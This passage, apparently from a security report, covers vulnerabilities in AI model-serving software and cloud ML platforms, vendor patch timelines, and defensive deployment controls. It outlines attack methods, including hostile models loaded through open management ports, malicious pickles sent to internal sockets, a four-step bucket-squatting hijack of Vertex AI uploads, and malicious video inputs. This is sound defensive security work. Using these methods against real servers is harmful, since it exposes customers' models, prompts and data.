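Google published its advisory first, on October 3, and promised fixed containers by October 13, 46 days after the TorchServe release. Customers who ran Google's containers outside Vertex AI had to either close the port and upgrade TorchServe themselves or wait for the fixed containers.

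AWS's advisory lists new images for PyTorch 2.0.1 and for PyTorch 1.13.1 on Amazon's Neuron chips, but none for PyTorch 2.0.0. Customers using 2.0.0 had to switch to a newer PyTorch version or install TorchServe 0.8.2 inside the old image.

The management port may also have stayed open in the new images. According to Google's advisory, version 0.8.2 changed the default management address to 127.0.0.1, but Oligo dates Meta's change to October 2, five weeks after that release. If Oligo is right, Amazon built its replacement images too early to include the change. Google also told customers to set the address and the list of permitted model sources themselves, which was safer whichever date is correct.

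### Why the managed endpoints escaped

According to AWS, customers who used these containers through SageMaker "are not affected", though its advisory gives no reason. Google explains that Vertex AI doesn't expose TorchServe's management API, so an outsider could not send the request that registers a hostile model.

The software on the managed endpoints may have been no safer. OSV's *GHSA-4mqg-h5jf-j9m7*, a copy of the TorchServe maintainers' advisory, lists three SageMaker images among those updated, so Amazon had evidently rebuilt them. The network around TorchServe protected SageMaker and Vertex AI customers, but it would have given less protection against an intruder already inside the provider's serving system. Neither Amazon nor Google has described what such an intruder could have reached.

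Some press coverage blurred this distinction. Dark Reading's headline named Google among the users that the flaws "light up", which could suggest that attackers were able to take over Google's own prediction service. But the article quotes Oligo's narrower finding that the flaw was in Amazon's and Google's Docker images and in "self-managed" SageMaker and Vertex AI. Oligo's wording is also confusing, because SageMaker and Vertex AI are managed services. It probably meant customers who ran the provider's container themselves. In the same announcement, Oligo acknowledged that the managed services had "compensating controls that reduce the exposure".

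In July 2024, after Kroll had found two more TorchServe flaws, AWS announced that SageMaker customers were again unaffected. AWS also said that the flaw that bypassed the list of permitted sources did not affect customers on EKS, but it gave them no such assurance about the open gRPC ports.

### From vLLM's fix to Red Hat's products

Closing the management port does not protect against CVE-2026-22778, the vLLM flaw that lets an attacker take over a server by sending a broken image and a malicious video. The attack uses ordinary inference requests, which any endpoint serving a video model must accept. Customers' safety therefore depended on how soon someone replaced the vulnerable copy of vLLM.

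vLLM released the fixed version, 0.14.1, on January 24 (vLLM, 2026), nine days before the flaw became public. Companies that include vLLM in their own products then had to add the fix, rebuild their images and publish them.

Red Hat, one of these companies, said the flaw could affect its AI Inference Server, OpenShift AI and Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI. AI Inference Server is a supported edition of vLLM, and OpenShift AI is a platform for running models on a company's own cluster. Red Hat builds all three products and customers deploy them, as they do with deep learning containers.

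Red Hat's tracking record, *CVE-2026-22778 vLLM* (2026), dates from 00:02 UTC on February 3, within a day of the disclosure. But customers waited more than three weeks for the first update, AI Inference Server 3.2.2, which Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:3461* (2026) announced on February 27. The OpenShift AI 3.3 update followed on March 4, according to OffSeq's *Red Hat Security Advisory* (2026).

Chainguard, which maintains patched software packages and images, was slightly faster. Its *CGA-86m7-jvmf-2w7h* (2026) covers a package that lets Triton run models through vLLM. Chainguard recorded the flaw on February 6 and fixed it on February 24.

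| Product | Date of update | Days after vLLM's fix | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainguard's Triton package with vLLM | February 24 | 31 | 22 |
| Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.2.2 | February 27 | 34 | 25 |
| Red Hat OpenShift AI 3.3 | March 4 | 39 | 30 |
| Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.3.5 | June 25 | 152 | 143 |

The June date comes from Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:30089* (2026), but it may not be when the 3.3 series was fixed. Red Hat released version 3.3.3 on May 11, and Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:16030* (2026) does not list the video flaw among that version's fixes. The 3.3 series may already have contained the repair, and Red Hat may just have recorded it late. Or the series may have stayed vulnerable until June, in which case customers who upgraded from 3.2.2 to 3.3.3 brought the flaw back. The June advisory doesn't give the product's vLLM version, so customers can't tell from the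 advisory alone which happened. They can check whether they have the June image, because Red Hat identifies it by a digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents.

The fix for the faulty FFmpeg decoder took even longer. It reached Red Hat's customers 171 days after the flaw became public because it first had to pass through OpenCV and vLLM.

Red Hat tends to release many fixes together. The February update lists 40 CVEs, including the prompt-embedding flaw and the unrestricted media downloads that vLLM's developers had first addressed several versions earlier. Batching gives customers fewer updates to test, but it may delay a critical fix. Red Hat sometimes fixed newer flaws faster. The June update also lists the bypass of vLLM's API key, CVE-2026-48746, which vLLM fixed in version 0.22.0. That version came out after the 0.21 series began on May 15, so Red Hat's fix came less than six weeks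 after vLLM's.

### Missing dates at AWS, Google and Microsoft

AWS publishes less about its vLLM containers than Red Hat does about its products. AWS has release notes for a container with vLLM 0.14.0, which is vulnerable to the video attack, and for one with 0.15.1, which is not. Neither set of notes has a date or mentions the flaw, and both refer customers to Amazon's security bulletins. vLLM's developers released 0.15.1 on February 5, so the container with that version can't be older than that, but it could be much newer.

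AWS tagged a SageMaker image with vLLM 0.14.0 on February 12, 19 days after the fixed version came out and ten days after the disclosure. Version 0.14.0 was vulnerable as originally released, but AWS may have added the fix to it, a common practice called backporting. When Chainguard fixed its own package, it raised only the revision at the end of the version number, so a scanner that reads just the main number would wrongly flag the fixed package as vulnerable.

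In *Amazon Deep Learning Containers for vLLM with EFA Support*, AWS promises to scan all the software in these container images and to update or patch it, but gives no deadline. AWS invites customers to subscribe to release notices, though they can easily postpone an upgrade if the notice doesn't mention that the old version lets attackers run code.

Old container images can stay in use for a long time. DJL, the Deep Java Library, is Amazon's software for running models from Java. Its *LMI V15 DLC containers release* (2025) describes an April 2025 SageMaker container with vLLM 0.8.4, which has the video flaw. If a customer created an endpoint from this container and never updated it, the endpoint could still have the flaw, even though the customer thinks of the service as managed.

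Amazon is more open about flaws in software it maintains itself. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85228* (2026) announced one in DJL. When a request contained a tensor, DJL used the tensor's stated shape to calculate how many bytes the data should take up. It stored the result as a 32-bit number, which wrapped around if the shape was large enough. For example, 65,536 by 16,384 values of four bytes each take up 2³² bytes, which a 32-bit number records as zero. A buffer far too small for the stated shape could then pass DJL's size check, and DJL would later read past the buffer's end. According to AWS, this could reveal information to an attacker without an account.

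Google's list of bulletins for its managed platform had no entry for vLLM or Triton as of late October 2026. Google may have judged that its service was not exposed, or patched it without an announcement. Microsoft appears to have published no dated notice of when it updated images containing vLLM or Triton, either for the video flaw or for the Triton flaws of August 2025. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long after the original fixes customers of these services were protected.

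### What limits the damage on a managed endpoint

A managed endpoint has a gateway in front of the inference server. SageMaker's gateway normally accepts only requests signed with AWS credentials, then passes them to the container's `/invocations` address. AWS included routing software for this address in an image for a multimodal edition of vLLM. On a self-managed server, the video attack could use the same address to bypass vLLM's API key. SageMaker's gateway blocks outsiders who lack credentials, but many companies put a public application in front of their endpoint. The application signs every request with the company's credentials, including one that contains a link to a malicious video.

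If an attacker runs code on the server, the damage then depends on how well the provider separates its customers, or tenants. Separate virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers on one machine, which share a kernel. The damage also depends on what the server can reach over the network. NIST's *CVE-2026-24779*, which describes one of vLLM's request-forgery flaws, warns that a compromised vLLM container could scan the internal network and contact other containers. An internal service that trusts every machine on that network would also accept the attacker's requests.

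Credentials are the third limit. A server that can read only its own model file gives an intruder little beyond that model and the requests passing through it. Broader permissions expose more, as the security researchers Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty showed in 2024. Lakshmanan (2024) reports in *Researchers Warn of Privilege Escalation Risks in Google's Vertex AI ML Platform* that they deployed a poisoned model in Vertex AI and used it to copy all the other fine-tuned models. They also used the permissions of custom jobs to gain access to every data service in the project. A project is a single customer's workspace, so the researchers did not gain access to other customers' workspaces. But companies often let staff test models downloaded from strangers, and one such model could have exposed everything the company had trained.

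### Attacks from one customer to another

Balassiano and Shaty worked for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2026 the team reported a way to cross that boundary, which it called "Pickle in the Middle". The flaw was in Google's Python library for Vertex AI, which customers install on their own computers. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket (a folder in Google's cloud), the library used one with a predictable name. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that anyone with a Google Cloud project could do this if they knew the ID of the victim's project, and such IDs are often public. The attack worked roughly as follows:

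1. The attacker works out the name of the victim's default bucket and creates a bucket with that name first.
2. The victim uploads a model, and the library puts it in the attacker's bucket.
3. The attacker replaces the model with one that contains a malicious pickle.
4. Vertex AI loads the replacement, and the attacker's code runs inside Google's serving infrastructure.

The attack works only if the victim has no default bucket in that region, as is common for a new project, and has not specified a bucket of their own. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the attack. The malicious model enters through the customer's own upload, so a gateway that checks inference requests would not stop it.

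Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google added a random value to the bucket's name in version 1.144.0 of the library, released on March 31. The value has 122 random bits, too many to guess. Version 1.148.0, released on April 15, also checks who owns the bucket, and this check works even if an attacker learns the name. Google could not install either fix for its customers, who had to update the library themselves. The flaw had no CVE when Unit 42 published it in June.

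Google had already dealt with a similar problem in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for recording and comparing training runs. Its bulletin of February 20, 2026 describes CVE-2026-2473, which let attackers create buckets with predictable names in advance, then steal or poison other customers' models or run code in their environments. It affected versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. The flaw Unit 42 later found was in 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. These appear to be versions of the same Python library, so Google had apparently fixed the bucket names in one part and missed another.

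Google told customers that CVE-2026-2473 required no action. If the version numbers do refer to the library, that advice is questionable for anyone with an old copy. In a bulletin on a different flaw that same day, Google told customers to update the library. Amazon's customers have similar software to maintain, the SageMaker Python library. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) covers two flaws in the part of that library that checks models for tampering before SageMaker deploys them.

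CVE-2025-12805, a flaw in a serving component of Red Hat's OpenShift AI, let a user in one namespace reach Llama Stack services in another. Namespaces divide an OpenShift cluster into separate areas for different teams or customers. The boundary between them is smaller than the one between two Google customers, but it matters just as much if a hosting company gives each client a namespace. OffSeq's *Red Hat Security Advisory* reports no official fix and suggests network rules that block traffic between namespaces. However, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:2695* (2026) lists the flaw for OpenShift AI 2.25.2, released on February 12, 2026, so customers should install that update as well as check their network rules.

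## Securing a deployment: ports, authentication and safe message formats

Suppose an insurance company serves a vision-language model to three of its teams from two machines, A and B, each holding two copies of the model. An API server on machine A receives all requests and passes some to machine B. vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* describes this layout. The teams send photos and videos of damaged cars, as files or links.

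vLLM's developers promise little about the security of this setup. Besides requiring an isolated network for traffic between the machines, vLLM's security guide warned in late October 2026 that vLLM doesn't isolate users who share a server process. The company therefore has to add most of the protection itself.

### The open ports

| Port | What uses it | Who needs it | If a stranger can connect |
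|---|---|---|---|
| 8000 | HTTP server on machine A | The teams' applications | Free use of the model, malicious media, control calls |
| 13345 | Messages between the API server and the copies on machine B | The two machines | Presumably forged messages or a crash |
| 29500 | PyTorch, to coordinate the copies | The two machines | PyTorch accepts the connection without checks |
| 14579 | KV cache transfer, if turned on | The two machines | Code execution in vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 |
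| 6379 | Ray, if the company uses it to start the workers | The two machines | Code execution on both machines |
| Operator's choice | gRPC server, if turned on | Trusted programs nearby | Free use of the model, or a shutdown |

Port 13345 comes from vLLM's sample command, but an operator can choose another. In vLLM's *Streamlined multi-node serving with Ray symmetric-run* (2025), worker machines use the Ray port to join the cluster.

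Each copy of the model fits on one machine, so the pickled messages that vLLM broadcasts to its workers should stay off the network. If the company chose a model too large for one machine, those messages would cross the network.

### An isolated network

The first control is a firewall, which should let machines A and B accept connections on the internal ports only from each other. This would have blocked outside access to most of the unsafe pickle sockets in vLLM and SGLang.

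Configuration settings are a weaker substitute. The company can give vLLM a private address through `VLLM_HOST_IP`, but PyTorch may still open a port on every interface. According to OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* (2025), vLLM itself previously opened the primary machine's broadcast socket on all interfaces in every multi-machine deployment, even those that never used it.

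A firewall can't stop an attacker who already controls machine A from reaching machine B, because B has to accept A's traffic. On a Kubernetes cluster, the operator also has to write the firewall rules. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* cover Dynamo, a system that runs engines such as vLLM across many machines. Dynamo's Kubernetes installer includes no network policy by default, and it opens a control service on port 9090 to every program in the cluster without authentication. NVIDIA warns that being able to reach a service over the network does not mean a program is authorized to use it.

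### What vLLM's API key covers

vLLM has no API key unless the operator sets one, as Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* shows. If the company sets a key, vLLM checks it only for addresses that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. An earlier edition of vLLM's guide listed only `/v1`, so the coverage depends on the version.

Several functions are available both with and without the key:

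| Purpose | Address that needs the key | Address that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | `/v1/chat/completions` | `/invocations` |
| Score texts | `/v1/score` | `/score` |
| Rank documents | `/v1/rerank` | `/rerank` |
| Change the model's behavior | `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | `/update_weights` |

The call that changes the number of running copies doesn't need the key either, and the optional gRPC server has no authentication. Red Hat describes the key as basic protection and "not a comprehensive security solution".

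### A gateway that forwards only listed routes

vLLM's guide recommends putting a reverse proxy, such as nginx or Envoy, in front of the server. The proxy acts as a gateway, and the firewall lets only the gateway reach port 8000. For the insurance company, it could handle a request as follows:

1. A team's application presents its own credential, which the gateway checks.
2. The gateway compares the requested address with a short list. These teams need only `/v1/chat/completions`, so it rejects everything else.
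3. It rejects oversized requests and limits expensive options. One such option, `n`, sets how many answers vLLM generates. vLLM allows up to 16,384, and the guide suggests 64 or 128 for public servers.
4. It adds vLLM's own key, which the teams never see, and forwards the request.

The gateway is especially important for vLLM because its control and chat endpoints share port 8000, so a firewall that filters by port can't block one without blocking the other. TorchServe's management API has its own port, which a firewall can close while leaving inference open.

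The gateway should also control the identifiers that determine which cached data teams share. Besides the cache salt, a request can include a `uuid` for each image, which vLLM uses in place of a hash of the image. If the claims team and the fraud team both label a photo "car-1", vLLM may answer the second team's request using the first team's photo. An attacker who guesses another team's identifier can cause this deliberately. The gateway can prevent it by replacing each identifier with a random one or adding a secret prefix for each team.

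However, a malicious video in a permitted chat request still gets through. The gateway limits possible attackers to people with credentials, but one team could still take over the server and read the others' prompts. vLLM's developers recommend a separate instance for each team that needs isolation. With four copies of the model and three teams, the company could do this, but a busy team could no longer use another's idle GPUs.

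### Access controls in Triton and SGLang

Triton can restrict access to groups of calls. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* gives the example of requiring one set of credentials for inference and another for loading models. The feature is still in beta. All users of a restricted group present the same secret, so Triton can't distinguish between them. If there is no gateway, NVIDIA recommends turning on mutual SSL for gRPC, which requires both client and server to present a certificate. It also advises turning off HTTP, gRPC or metrics if the deployment doesn't need them.

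NVIDIA's guide tells developers to treat values in a request as untrusted even if the caller has logged in, and to check them before using them to open files, fetch addresses, start programs or decode media. Many of the flaws in the earlier sections come from those uses.

By default, SGLang's HTTP server listens on 127.0.0.1 and has no API key. According to SGLang's *Native API*, administrative calls such as `/update_weights_from_disk` return an error unless the operator has set a separate admin key, and the user key doesn't work for them. An attacker who steals a user key therefore can't use it to replace the model, whereas vLLM uses a single key for both chat and adapter loading.

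CERT/CC reported in July 2026 that SGLang's `/server_info` call returned API keys and information about the server's encryption key file if an operator set only the admin key (CVE-2026-15977).

### Encrypted and authenticated connections

With mutual TLS, two programs each present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key before they exchange messages. An intruder elsewhere on the company's network could then neither read their traffic nor send messages to either program. ZeroMQ's CURVE encryption provides similar protection using a key pair for each program.

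vLLM's internal channels have no encryption of their own. Its guide suggests IPsec, which encrypts traffic at the network level, or a small proxy beside each vLLM process that handles mutual TLS. Dynamo supports mutual TLS for requests between its components, but its ZeroMQ channels have neither encryption nor authentication.

Reading this traffic can be enough to expose prompts. Engines can publish events that list what is in their KV caches, so a router can send each request to a machine that has already processed the request's opening text. Some of these events contain token IDs, which anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn back into text. Dynamo's own events contain hashes instead, but an attacker can hash likely phrases and look for matches.

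A certificate identifies who sent a message but doesn't show that the message is safe. An attacker who controls machine A can use A's certificate to send a malicious pickle to B. Programs must also accept only the peers they expect, or they may set up an encrypted connection to an attacker, as LMDeploy could have done.

### Data-only messages

Using JSON or msgpack instead of pickle protects a server against malicious pickles from a compromised partner, which encryption doesn't. The server still needs authentication, as Llama Stack's fix showed.

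Operators mostly depend on the developers for this control. In March 2026 SGLang's developers changed their contribution guide to recommend msgpack and tell contributors to "never use" pickle for data from the network. The rule applies to new code, and SGLang still used pickle for internal messages by default four months later. Operators should therefore check which message format their installed version uses, including in any extensions like the one that caused LMCache to return from msgpack to pickle.

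### Blocked outbound traffic

Machine A has to contact machine B and the company's photo store, and little else. A firewall can block every other outgoing connection from machine A. If a user then sends a link to an internal database, the download fails even if vLLM's own check has a bug. The same rule would have stopped TorchServe from fetching a stranger's model and LMDeploy from connecting to an attacker's machine.

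Requests to the cloud's metadata service may bypass the network's firewall, so the company should require session tokens for the service or block its address on the machine itself.

vLLM's list of permitted download sites adds a second check. The company can put only the photo store on it and set `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`, so that a permitted site can't redirect the download elsewhere.

None of this stops a malicious video that a user uploads inside the request. It also doesn't protect files on the machine. One of the SGLang flaws from July, CVE-2026-15974, let an image link read local files as well as internal addresses, and reading a local file creates no network traffic. If an attacker runs code, the outbound rule makes it harder to download tools or open a reverse shell, but they can still hide stolen data in the model's answers.

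### Unprivileged containers and approved models

The company should run vLLM in a container under an ordinary account, with a read-only system folder and only the privileges it needs. This limits attacks such as the one on Triton's log file. It does not protect the model, the teams' prompts or the credentials in vLLM's own process, since the server needs them to work. The company can limit what an attacker could steal by giving the process a key that reads only one model. If it uses Ray, it can also list environment variables that vLLM should not copy to machine B.

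The company can keep an internal store of reviewed model files. NVIDIA advises operators to pin each model to an exact revision and each container image to its digest, so that nobody can swap the contents later. It also warns that some ready-made deployment templates turn on `trust_remote_code`, so finding the setting enabled doesn't mean anyone decided it was safe.

SGLang can check model files against a list of checksums. If the operator does not provide one, SGLang uses the checksums from the model's own Hugging Face repository. This should catch a damaged or altered copy, but presumably not malicious files published by the model's author, because their checksums would match.

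### Prompt patching

An image pinned to a digest also doesn't receive patches until someone changes the digest. The company therefore needs a person who watches for advisories and can deploy a new version within hours, given how soon someone tried to exploit the LMDeploy flaw.

vLLM's security policy affects how much warning that person gets. The developers fix critical and high-severity flaws in private, and may tell selected vendors a few days before the release. They fix moderate and low-severity flaws in public, so an attacker who reads the code changes can learn of one before operators have a release to install. The memory-address leak counted as only moderate when it returned, although such a leak can help an attacker take over a server.

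The policy also places code execution in multi-machine deployments under "high" instead of "critical". That is reasonable for vLLM's users overall, most of whom probably run one machine. A company that runs vLLM across two machines should treat such flaws as critical unless its internal network is well isolated.

Patching can't help when no patch exists, as with several SGLang flaws when they were published and any new flaw in TorchServe. Fixes can also be lost after they are made. In April 2026 an SGLang developer noted in zwang86's thread that a merge had silently dropped 137 lines from one copy of the code, including the safer pickle reader from the March patch, though the main version still had that reader.

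### Which controls would have worked

The table shows how each control alone would have affected six kinds of attack from the earlier sections. "Weakened" means that fewer people could have carried out the attack, or that it would have worked against fewer versions or done less damage. The ratings are judgments based on how the attacks worked, since nobody has tested all the combinations.

| Control | Model loaded through an open management API | Pickle sent to an internal socket | Malicious video | Image link to an internal address | Hidden code in a public model | Cache timing |
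|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall around internal and management ports | Blocked | Blocked | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Gateway with logins and a route list | Blocked | Missed | Weakened | Weakened | Missed | Weakened |
| Mutual TLS or CURVE between machines | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data-only messages | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
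| Blocked outbound traffic | Blocked | Weakened | Weakened | Blocked | Weakened | Missed |
| Unprivileged container | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Missed | Weakened | Missed |
| Approved model sources | Blocked | Missed | Missed | Missed | Weakened | Missed |
| Prompt patching | Weakened | Weakened | Blocked | Weakened | Weakened | Missed |

Only patching blocks the malicious video, because the video arrives through the one route that has to stay open. Patching counts as blocking the attack because vLLM released the fix before the flaw became public. If an attacker had found the flaw before then, the company would have had only the three controls that weaken the attack. Against cache timing attacks, the gateway keeps out outsiders, but it would need to add a separate salt for each team to protect the teams from one another.

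### The dispute over defaults

Most of these controls are optional, and researchers and maintainers disagree about whether they should be. Orca Security gave the flaw in SGLang's broker a near-maximum severity score because the broker was open by default, while the maintainers pointed to private networks and worried about speed.

The speed argument is weak for small control messages. Even at 500 nanoseconds per message, the top of the range that zwang86 measured for SGLang's filtered pickle reader, 2,000 messages would add only one millisecond. That figure covers filtering, not encryption, and encrypting gigabytes of KV cache could take far longer, so the developers have a better case for leaving that bulk traffic unencrypted on a dedicated network.

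A more serious objection is that someone has to create keys, distribute them to every machine and replace them when they leak, which zwang86 gave as a reason to prefer msgpack over signed messages. But TensorRT-LLM creates its key automatically at startup, and listening on a local address requires no key.

The maintainers are probably right that most servers are on private networks. Oligo found some on the public internet, but its scans can't measure what share of all servers these were. A private network is still a poor reason for an open default, because many people and programs inside a company can reach the servers on it. Relying on the network also means assuming that the software listens only where the operator configures it to, which SGLang's broker didn't do.

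Closed defaults also make mistakes easier to notice. If a server accepts only local connections and another machine needs to reach it, the deployment fails at once and the operator changes a setting. If the server accepts connections from any machine, the deployment works, and the operator may not find out that the port is open until someone attacks it.
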